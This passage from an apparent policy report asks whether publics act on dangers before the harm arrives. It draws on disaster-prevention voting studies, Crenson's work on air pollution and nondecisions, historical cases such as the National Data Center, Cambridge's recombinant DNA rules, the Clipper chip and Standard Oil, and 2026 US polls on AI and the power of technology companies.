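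The results of a programme called Project Impact are more hopeful. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders, which made the work much more visible than usual. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the vote shifted 1.9% more towards the Democrats, who held the presidency, in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

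### Do voters really dislike prevention?

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic and wrote that they "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens and colleagues object that county election results cannot show what voters want. A voter might strongly favour flood defences but not know that the president had paid for any.

Researchers surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. When asked in 2021 whether the government should put prevention or relief first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Before respondents were told of the distinction, 30% brought up prevention in their own words, about as many as brought up relief. This makes it less likely that people were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

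The same survey asked people to judge imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, or had declined to do so. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes and found 11 referendums since 1990 that state legislatures had put on the ballot solely to fund preparation for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums. The sample is small, and supporters may have waited until after a disaster to call the vote, but the result suggests that the public does not care only about relief.

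Politicians seem to underestimate this support. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. Gilens and colleagues say the legislators in that study wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's colleagues, has since told officials that they are wrong to expect punishment for spending on prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he says a backlash is unlikely if the project is bipartisan and not wasteful, and if officials explain what losses it would avoid.

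*Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) found no sign that living through a disaster makes people keener on preparing for the next one. The researchers asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People whom disasters had affected divided the money in much the same way as everyone else, whether the researchers relied on their own accounts or on county records of injuries and damage. Patient people gave slightly more to preparedness.

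Information did increase support for preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Respondents who received no such information gave preparedness about $44 million on average, and those who were told gave about $5 million more. In a second experiment, support for a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage was nearly five points higher on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million. Both effects were modest, but they appeared among both Republicans and Democrats.

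So people do not seem to learn the value of prevention simply by suffering harm. The Californian vote is consistent with this. Los Angeles voters had watched another city flood in 2005, not their own, and were then offered a specific, costed remedy on the ballot. Visible harm may lead to action mainly by getting a question put to voters, many of whom would have given much the same answer before.

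The median person in Bechtel and Mannino's survey gave preparedness 48% of the money. By their figures, the federal government had spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so people who want a nearly even split are asking for an enormous increase in preparedness spending, as Gilens and colleagues point out. Bechtel and Mannino were more pessimistic and read the 48% as a reluctance to invest in preparedness.

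Voters might also have a good reason not to reward prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which fully rational voters re-elect politicians who they know spend too little on prevention, and would punish one who spent more. They do this because they know less than politicians about how likely a disaster is, and a corrupt politician can profit from a prevention project that nobody needs.

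As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 80 of 100 politicians are honest, 20 are corrupt, and one threat in ten is serious enough to justify spending on prevention. Honest politicians spend only when the threat is serious, so on average eight of them do. All 20 corrupt politicians spend regardless. A voter who sees a politician spend, and cannot judge the threat herself, should conclude that there is about a 71% chance (20 in 28) that the politician is corrupt. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs will then avoid spending even when the threat is serious.

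Measures against AI power concentration invite suspicion, and voters have some reason to distrust them when they cannot tell what the people proposing them want. A president who asks for authority over AI companies may want to protect the public from them, or may want control of their systems for himself. A company that calls for strict licences may be worried about safety or about its competitors.

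*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) tested a related idea in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament who differed in what they had done about a flood and whether it had worked. They gave more credit for attempts at relief than for attempts at preparedness, but valued the two about equally when they knew that the measures had worked. Hartmann found no evidence that suspicion of corruption explained the difference. Respondents expected preparedness to fail more often, which supports the model's explanation based on uncertainty more than the one based on corrupt motives.

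Participants also showed some sign of learning. Over the experiment's six rounds, people who repeatedly saw preparedness work became more willing to reward it. Voters in a place that floods every year can learn this way, but citizens are unlikely to get repeated chances to compare a country that guarded against an AI-enabled power grab with one that did not.

These studies undermine the claim that voters do not care about prevention, but the problem of incentives largely remains. Survey respondents rewarded prevention when someone told them which governor had paid for it. In a real election, nobody has to tell voters this, and they have little reason to find out for themselves. Because prevention has so little salience for voters, politicians who need votes will attend to more salient issues first.

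### Some issues never reach the agenda

All of this assumes that someone proposes a preventive measure for voters to support or ignore. The political scientist Matthew Crenson studied cases where nobody did. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), he asked why many American cities took so long to treat dirty air as a political issue, even though their air had been polluted for years.

Crenson's best-known comparison is between Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. Gary was much larger, but the two had a similar mix of residents and similarly filthy air. East Chicago passed a law to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't pass one until 1962. Crenson traced much of the delay to the structure of local industry. US Steel had founded Gary in 1906 and still dominated it, whereas East Chicago's industry was divided among several companies.

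US Steel did surprisingly little to stop a smoke law. Its managers did not campaign against one, and when activists complained about the smoke, the managers tended to agree that it was a problem and then do nothing. Crenson argued that the company did not need to do more because its reputation for power was enough. Gary's leaders knew how much the city depended on the company and guessed what it would want, so they left the subject alone for years. The company's silence also made campaigning harder, because there was no public fight to attract attention.

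Crenson then looked for the same pattern in interviews with local leaders in about 50 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where people thought industry was powerful. Strong party organisations could also keep it from becoming an issue, because they depended on giving favours to particular supporters, and clean air benefits everyone. This resembles what Healy and Malhotra later found about direct payments and votes.

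Sometimes a company did hint that it might leave. In 1969, Carl Weigand was the acting chief of air pollution control responsible for a smelting plant in the same part of Indiana. According to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018), he said that year that a company sometimes only had to telephone a councillor or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation", and officials would stop enforcing the rules. Such a call leaves little trace, and a council that expects one may give way before it comes.

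This explanation is very hard to prove because it concerns why something did not happen. Political scientists use the word "nondecision" for a choice that someone has the power to keep from coming up, and does. A nondecision leaves no vote to count and no losing side to interview. If a researcher finds no sign that a company used its influence, the company may have had complete influence or none. The explanation fits both possibilities, so it cannot be tested on that evidence.

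Raymond Wolfinger, a critic of the idea of nondecisions, pressed this objection in 1971. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had introduced the idea, and Frederick Frey was more sympathetic to it than Wolfinger was. In his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, Wolfinger noted that he and Frey agreed on several points, including that Bachrach and Baratz's research methods were unsatisfactory and that researchers could usefully study how governments make policy one issue at a time.

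Crenson's comparison was a serious attempt to answer this kind of criticism, because East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done if a single company had not dominated it. But two cities can differ in many ways, and people in Gary may have kept quiet for reasons of their own. A steelworker could dislike the smoke but accept it to keep his job. The historian Andrew Hurley emphasises divisions of race and class in Gary, which manufacturers and wealthy white suburbanites exploited to protect their interests. Residents who distrusted one another would have found it harder to campaign together, regardless of how much US Steel intimidated the council.

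The wider survey makes coincidence less likely, but it cannot fully distinguish fear of a company from an honest judgement that the town needs it. To tell them apart, a researcher would want to know what residents and councillors said in private. If most of them wanted a law and thought it worth the risk to jobs, but nobody would propose one, Crenson's explanation would be hard to reject. If they had weighed the risk and preferred to leave the mills alone, Gary's inaction would look more like a choice.

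It would be just as hard to tell why a government had never proposed limits on an AI company. Ministers might think the limits unnecessary, or they might expect the company to move its data centres and tax payments to another country. The company would not have to threaten to leave, and business tends to have most influence over issues that few voters follow. Better public information would help in the first case if the ministers were mistaken, but it would help less in the second. Gary's residents could see and smell the smoke every day, and their city still acted 13 years later than its neighbour.

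## Has the public ever acted on a technology before the harm?

People have sometimes acted faster than Gary did against its smoke, and on much less evidence. Since the 1960s, Americans have stopped or restricted at least four technologies before they hurt anyone: a federal data bank, a type of genetic research, a chip for encrypting phone calls, and a Pentagon system for searching personal records. They acted on medicines, social media and the oil industry only after the damage was plain.

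### The National Data Center

In the early 1960s, American economists wanted better access to statistics their government had already collected. A committee under Richard Ruggles of Yale found that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers often could not tell what data existed. In April 1965 the committee recommended a national data centre. A government consultant and then a presidential task force endorsed the plan (Kraus, 2013, *Statistical Dèjá Vu*).

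The centre would be useful mainly because it could link records from different agencies. A researcher might match tax returns to welfare payments to see whether a programme reduced poverty, but an investigator could use the same linked records to look up one family.

Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, chaired a House subcommittee on invasions of privacy. At its hearings in July 1966, the plan's supporters could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on citizens. Gallagher accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by".

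Most people learned of the plan from newspaper reports of the hearings. One New Jersey paper ran the headline "A Giant Peeping Tom", and the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* both opposed the centre. Citizens wrote to Congress and the president, and the Daughters of the American Revolution, a patriotic women's society, passed a resolution. Edgar Dunn, the government's consultant, wrote that he did not have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off". He later admitted that saying so little about privacy had been "a gigantic oversight".

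Congress never voted on the centre. In 1967 the budget office, which was in charge of the plan, promised to store only summaries and samples. It drafted a bill that nobody introduced. Gallagher's subcommittee recommended in 1968 that the government wait until it had fully explored how to protect privacy, and by 1970 officials had stopped work.

The controversy also drew attention to the records agencies already kept. A Senate survey counted more than three billion records on individuals. Congress eventually passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits what federal agencies may share about people without their consent and requires agencies to announce new systems of records.

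Stopping the central data bank did not stop data collection. Gallagher complained in 1970 that "slightly less ambitious versions" had followed, including an Army data bank on protest activities. Companies could build their own data banks, since the Privacy Act covered only the government. In *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, Holt calls the outcome a "pyrrhic victory" because legislators worried so much about the state that they let private companies become the main keepers of Americans' personal data. That is a fair criticism of the law, though companies might have gathered the data even if the government had built its centre.

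The Privacy Act is still in use. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked its system for checking immigration status to Social Security records, so states could check voters' citizenship in bulk. The League of Women Voters and others sued. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Sooknanan (2026) struck down the expanded system in June 2026, partly because it violated the act. She traced the act's origins to the outcry over the National Data Center, and found that states were already removing citizens from the voter rolls because of inaccurate records.

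In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (September 2026), the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the system while it appealed. The justices thought that a 1996 immigration law probably overrode the older protections. The 1960s campaign had given citizens grounds to sue 60 years later, but a few clauses in the 1996 law may have removed them.

### Genetic research in Cambridge

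Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, some of the biologists who developed it called for a pause in the riskiest experiments because they feared they might create dangerous bacteria. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, the most secure.

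Nearly everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist. Science for the People, a left-wing group that had grown out of the antiwar movement, sent them an open letter arguing that the public had to take part in such decisions. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the campaign soon became local because Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The city's permit process required a public meeting about the building work. Harvard advertised the meeting among the classified notices in a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to hear the argument. On 8 June 1976 the weekly *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary in Mayor Alfred Vellucci's office noticed it.

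Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, but he also had a serious reason to worry about these laboratories, since people lived very close to them and shared their sewers. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the work was safe, he recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. The NIH had left laboratories to manage the risk, but Vellucci treated it as a public health matter. This gave the city a legal way to intervene, because Massachusetts towns could prohibit whatever they judged a danger to health.

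After two crowded hearings, the council voted for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended. Scheffler says the ban covered all recombinant DNA work. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reports a 5–4 vote to ban only P3 and P4 experiments, and objects that lower-risk work continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The narrower account is more likely to be correct, since the activists wrote within weeks of the vote and wanted a wider ban.

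The council also asked for a board to study the risks. In a letter to the council, the City of Cambridge (1976) explained how the city manager, James Sullivan, had chosen its members. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of experts, because the experts were the people who disagreed. Instead he picked residents from different walks of life, including a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a specialist in infectious diseases and a businessman who had been mayor. Most modern citizens' panels, by contrast, choose members by lot.

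The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Meanwhile, scientists set up street stalls and showed council representatives round their laboratories. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

The council made almost all of its recommendations law in February. The ordinance banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. According to the National Library of Medicine, it also required those committees to include laboratory technicians and made safety training mandatory for workers. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance.

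The process delayed some experiments by about seven months, and the rules continued to annoy scientists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was finished.

The feared accidents did not happen. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as experience accumulated, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). In Cambridge, the city committee had lost too many members by 1979 to enforce the city's own rules, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed them. This became known only in 1980, when a new company called Biogen asked about opening a laboratory.

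Biogen wanted Cambridge to restore its rules. The company needed to be near Harvard and MIT, and it preferred a city that had already debated the issue to neighbouring towns that might still do so. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, had tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, but gave up on the site after 200 residents turned up to question its founders and officials considered a complete ban. In 1981 Cambridge passed a revised ordinance that allowed large-scale production, with annual inspections and health monitoring at the companies' expense.

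By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules of this kind, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that the rules helped by giving investors certainty. There is stronger evidence that the rules did not drive the industry away, since Biogen's own papers show that the company put closeness to the two universities first.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, told the *Crimson* that people's fears were both overblown and underblown. The public debate was almost entirely about accidents, he said, and people ignored the possibility of someone using the technique as a weapon.

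### The Clipper chip and Total Information Awareness

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls that left the government a way to listen. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves. Nobody had to use the chip, but officials hoped that large government orders would make it the standard.

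Cryptographers and civil liberties groups warned against the Clipper chip, and many technology companies joined them because they doubted that foreign customers would buy phones the US government could tap. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gathered about 50,000 signatures by email, in one of the first large online petitions. In a March 1994 Time/CNN poll of Americans, 80% opposed the chip after the pollsters described it.

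A few months later, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw. Each chip sent a coded block of data that identified its key to the authorities, and the receiving chip used a code of only 16 bits to check that the block was genuine. Someone trying random blocks would find a false one that passed after about 65,000 attempts, and could then use the encryption without the government being able to decrypt it. Hardly anyone bought the phones, and the scheme had ended by 1996.

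Encryption without a government key later became normal in web browsers and mobile phones. But in 1994 Congress required phone companies to make their networks easy to tap. Documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had spent years secretly weakening commercial encryption.

In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon's research agency began a project called Total Information Awareness. It was meant to search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings, purchases and medical files, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, directed the office that ran it. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, though an appeals court overturned the verdict. The office's logo showed an eye on top of a pyramid, looking down at the globe.

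The public heard of the project in November 2002, when the *New York Times* described it and the paper's conservative columnist William Safire attacked it under the headline "You Are a Suspect". The American Civil Liberties Union and several conservative groups campaigned together against it. Congress had just set a precedent by banning Operation TIPS, which Kraus also describes. Under that Justice Department plan, workers in certain industries would have reported what they saw in public. In early 2003, Senator Ron Wyden persuaded Congress to demand a report on the Pentagon's project and to forbid its use on Americans without approval. Poindexter resigned that August, after a separate outcry over a plan to let traders bet on events such as terrorist attacks, and Congress cut off the project's funding in September.

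The law exempted some foreign intelligence work, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that parts of the project had moved to a research group at NSA headquarters under new code names, including "Topsail" and "Basketball". The NSA was also collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a separate secret programme, which Congress ended only in 2015, two years after Snowden's leak. In 2003 Congress could close an office and cancel its budget, but most citizens could not find out whether the work had stopped.

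### Medicines and social media

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry's power in December 1959. A few companies held the patents on many important medicines, and his staff found one company selling a steroid for more than ten times what the materials cost. His 1961 bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years. By June 1962, senators friendly to the industry had removed most of what he wanted, with the Kennedy administration's help.

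A month later, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a Food and Drug Administration official, had refused to approve thalidomide. By then the drug had harmed an estimated 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Kelsey could refuse because of a 1938 law, which Congress had passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. The story, and photographs of the children, revived Kefauver's bill, and Congress passed it that autumn without a dissenting vote.

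The bill had changed a great deal by then. Companies now had to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, but they did not have to share their patents. The children's injuries gave Congress a strong reason to require better testing, but a much less obvious reason to limit the industry's power. Similarly, after a disaster caused by an AI system, Congress might impose strict tests but leave the largest companies as powerful as before, or more powerful if smaller competitors could not afford the tests.

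Social media had critics from the start. In 2007 Facebook users protested when a feature called Beacon showed their friends what they had bought on other websites. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of deceiving users about privacy, and Facebook agreed to outside audits for 20 years. In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was helping Ted Cruz's presidential campaign with data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge, but the report drew little attention.

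In March 2018, the *Observer* and the *New York Times* published a fuller version of the story, with a whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, and a connection to Donald Trump's election. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz that also collected their friends' data, so as many as 87 million people were affected. This time Facebook's chief executive had to answer questions in Congress, and the company later paid a $5 billion fine. Six years after the scandal, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

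Much of the Cambridge Analytica story had been public for more than two years by 2018, when new coverage included a witness and tied the story to an election result that many readers were already upset about. The scandal may also have misled people about the danger, since Britain's data regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had relied mostly on common methods.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and within about ten years it controlled around 90% of American oil refining, partly because of secret discounts from the railways. Critics attacked it in print as early as 1881. Congress outlawed monopolies in 1890, and two years later Ohio's highest court ordered the company's Ohio branch to leave the trust that combined its companies. The owners reorganised under New Jersey's more permissive laws.

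Ida Tarbell, the daughter of an independent oil producer in Pennsylvania, described Standard Oil's methods in a series for *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 to 1904. She worked from court records, official reports and interviews with one of the company's executives. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break the company into 34 parts.

It is hard to say how much of this was Tarbell's doing. President Theodore Roosevelt was already bringing cases against other monopolies, and new oilfields in Texas had helped competitors cut Standard's share of refining to less than two-thirds. Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer as their price rose. Even so, the break-up ended Standard's control, 41 years after the company was founded.

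### Why some action came early

The table compares the seven cases. "Cost of delay" means what people stood to lose if the technology or business was held back.

| Case | Visible target | Organised opponents | Body able to say no | Cost of delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Data Center | One proposal | Members of Congress, newspapers, civic groups | Congress | Slower social research | Shelved by 1970; privacy law in 1974; agencies and companies built their own data banks |
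| Cambridge research | One laboratory | Activist scientists, the mayor | City council | About seven months for some experiments | Went ahead in 1977 under local rules |
| Clipper chip | One device | Cryptographers, civil liberties groups, technology companies | Buyers | Harder wiretaps | Dead by 1996; NSA weakened encryption in secret |
| Total Information Awareness | One Pentagon office | Civil liberties and conservative groups | Congress | Possibly a missed plot | Defunded in 2003; parts continued in secret |
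| Medicines | High prices, then injured children | Kefauver and his staff | Congress | Slower arrival of new drugs | Strict testing from 1962; patents untouched |
| Social media | No single one until 2018 | Privacy groups | Regulators, mostly after the fact | Less of a free service that billions used | Fines, but no general US privacy law |
| Standard Oil | One company | Rival producers, journalists | Courts | Possibly dearer oil | Broken up in 1911 |

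Hardly anyone yet depended on the four technologies that people stopped or restricted early. Delay inconvenienced some researchers and officials, but no household had to give anything up. This sets the four cases apart from Standard Oil more clearly than a visible target or a body able to say no, since Standard Oil's critics had both and early action still did not follow. The pattern fits the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known, although in these cases that ignorance did not keep people from acting.

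Ownership mattered too, because the federal government was behind three of the four cases and opponents could target a budget or a purchase. A private company usually doesn't need permission to launch a product. Harvard is also private, but it needed a building permit, and the city of Cambridge had broad powers over public health. Residents of the many American towns that now oppose data centres can likewise object to a building before a local council.

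The public also had help from people with inside knowledge. Biologists, cryptographers and members of Congress noticed the plans first, and newspapers spread the news. Most citizens could understand that the government would be able to tap a phone, even though very few can have understood how a 16-bit code worked.

Americans acted before these technologies had done any damage, but they also drew on similar harms they already knew. For Vellucci, that harm was the dead fish. History News Network cites the historian Sarah Igo's view that the National Data Center focused existing unease about computerised data more than it created new unease. The *Wall Street Journal* reminded readers in 1966 that federal agencies had been known to harass individuals and businesses.

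Cambridge got the most durable result of the four, perhaps because it set conditions on the research instead of trying to stop it. The city kept a way to check that the conditions were met, and it could rewrite the rules when the industry changed. Where opponents won an outright cancellation, officials or companies often did something similar somewhere less visible.

AI power concentration mostly resembles the cases where the public acted late. Private companies build the technology, huge numbers of people use it, and no single decision marks the point at which a company becomes too powerful. But the public could still see and oppose some steps towards it. For example, a plan to buy robot soldiers would be a single proposal, with a price, that Congress could refuse to fund.

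### How far the cases can be trusted

Seven well-known cases cannot show how often early action works, because successful campaigns are better remembered than ignored warnings. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how warnings about the polygraph, or lie detector, went unheeded. An American judge refused to admit its results as early as 1922, and scientists repeatedly criticised it. Yet by 1983 more than a million people a year were taking the test outside the federal government, mostly for jobs. Congress did not ban most private employers from using it until 1988.

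The comparison also counts early action as a success, though some of it may have been a mistake. Carl Kaysen, who chaired the task force on the National Data Center, argued that its dangers were unlikely and that better statistics would have led to better policy. Nobody can now test whether he was right. Opponents of the centre also criticised the census, and members of Congress introduced 114 bills between 1967 and 1970 to limit the questions that people had to answer. None passed, but they could have damaged some of the government's most useful data. The Cambridge moratorium guarded against accidents that never happened, though it did little harm.

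Early control of a technology can concentrate power. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Act made categories of nuclear research secret by default and gave the government a monopoly on the materials. *Issues in Science and Technology* describes how officials then used secrecy to silence critics, including scientists who had campaigned for civilian control. A government that took charge of advanced AI to protect the public could also use secrecy to silence its critics.

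The most important limit is that none of these technologies could have removed the public's leverage, as AI might. The data bank and the Pentagon's search system might have helped officials track their opponents, but voters could still have elected people to close them. Standard Oil was enormously rich, but it still had to obey court orders because it had no means of resisting them.

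## What does the public think about AI and power, and does it act on it?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast and that big technology companies have too much power. Yet hardly anyone names AI when pollsters ask about the country's biggest problem. The clearest case of large numbers of people acting against the AI industry is local votes on data centres, though many of those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

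### How worried people are

In a poll published on 8 October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

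The overall figure was almost the same in February, when 63% said "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The gap between the parties is less certain, because a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have changed some Republicans' minds by October, or the two pollsters may have got different results because they worded the question and recruited respondents differently.

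In its self-funded poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for the widely reported total of 73%. The 38% is a better guide to how many are seriously worried, because the question itself raised the danger and "somewhat" is an easy answer to give. But 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development".

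The longest survey series comes from Pew Research Center, which the Pew Charitable Trusts fund. Since 2021, it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the share who were more concerned at 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. That share jumped to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT and similar chatbots spread, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Only 9% were more excited than concerned in June 2026, half the share in 2021.

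AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, but this measure of concern hardly moved, and some others fell. When Fox News asked voters to describe their feelings about AI, the share who said they were afraid or called it dangerous fell from 16% in 2023 to 10% in June 2026, while the share who called it innovative or helpful doubled to 14%. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, written by a pollster for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found voters almost evenly split, with 42% expecting AI to be more helpful and 39% more harmful. Respondents worried more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control.

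*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers polled by Gallup worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. That worry is more personal than concern about the fate of humanity, so it may be more likely to affect votes.

Americans are also gloomier about AI than people in many other places. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos poll covering 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A campaign that appeals to Americans' fears might fail in countries where people mainly hope to benefit from AI.

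### Who people think has too much power

Fox News has twice asked voters whether Big Tech or big government is the greater threat to the country's future. In 2019, 58% chose government and 35% chose technology companies. In June 2026, 52% chose Big Tech and 47% chose big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly ran the survey of 1,002 registered voters for the network.

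With a sample of that size, the margin of error on the gap between the two answers is about six points, so Big Tech's five-point lead could be due to chance. The 28-point swing since 2019 is far too large to be. Donald Trump was president in both years, so a change of party in the White House does not explain the swing. One of the pollsters, Chris Anderson, thinks AI has made voters reconsider where power lies, but the question did not mention AI. People could have been thinking of social media, online shopping or the technology billionaires who had become prominent in politics.

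The poll question closest to AI power concentration comes from CBS News (2026), for which YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May 2026. It asked whether AI companies were encouraging AI's use for each of four purposes. 78% said yes to "give themselves more power", and the same share said yes to "replace human workers with AI". Fewer thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine (71%) or make people's tasks easier (68%). Most people across party lines thought the companies wanted more power, including 83% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 75% of Republicans.

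These people were judging the companies' motives. They might think that every company wants more power but that AI companies will not get enough of it to matter. In another, more direct YouGov survey, 71% of 1,275 adults said that big technology companies and their chief executives had too much power, and only 2% said they had too little. The Little Tech Association commissioned that survey in July 2026. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* points out that the association promotes the interests of smaller technology companies, and that its largest funders include Yelp and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Both could gain from limits on the biggest firms, but the result is still believable because CBS and Fox have no such interest and found similar suspicion.

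Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) shows how much the wording matters. In July 2026 Navigator, a progressive polling group that also advises on political messages, asked people in closely contested congressional districts to choose between two descriptions of AI chief executives. The description of them as "part of a corrupt elite" got 65%, and a more positive one got 22%. But the first description also accused them of selling addictive products, manipulating politics and profiting at everyone else's expense, so someone who objected only to the addictive products might well have chosen it.

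Three months earlier, Navigator had given a national sample a list of industries and asked them to pick up to three that had too much influence over US politics. Oil and gas companies came first with 40%, and 34% picked technology and AI companies. Although 34% is much lower than 71%, the two surveys are compatible, because many people think technology companies are too powerful but would put oil companies or some other industry ahead of them.

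None of these questions tests whether people know about AI power concentration. "Too much power" could refer to a shop's dependence on one company's advertising. Most of the questions also concern companies, whereas the most worrying routes to extreme concentration involve a head of government who controls powerful AI. Fox's question makes people choose between company and state, so they can't say that they fear the two working together. The research group Clearer Thinking did ask about power concentration by name, and the issue ranked fifth of 16 concerns about AI.

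Most people also doubt that anyone in charge will handle AI well. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the CBS poll, 67% thought government policy would not ensure appropriate uses of AI, a view held by 80% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans, whose party held the presidency. When the Little Tech Association listed institutions ranging from small businesses to Congress, nearly half of its respondents trusted none of them to manage AI.

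That leaves no group the public clearly prefers to have in control. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide how it develops. Respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists above the companies, which came fourth. But in an earlier Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments and Congress. That poll seems not to have included scientists as an option. If people distrust both politicians and companies, they may choose whichever option sounds most competent.

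Distrust has not stopped people from using AI products. In the Little Tech Association's survey, 72% had used AI in the previous three months, and more than three in five of those users described a positive experience. Fox found that 18% of voters used AI every day in June 2026, up from 11% a year before. It also found that 79% felt they controlled technology rather than the reverse, the same as nearly 30 years ago. A person who finds a chatbot useful and feels in control of it has little reason to give it up, even if she thinks its maker is too powerful. So there is little sign that customers are giving up AI products in protest, which is one of the forms of leverage they still have.

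### Why so few people name AI

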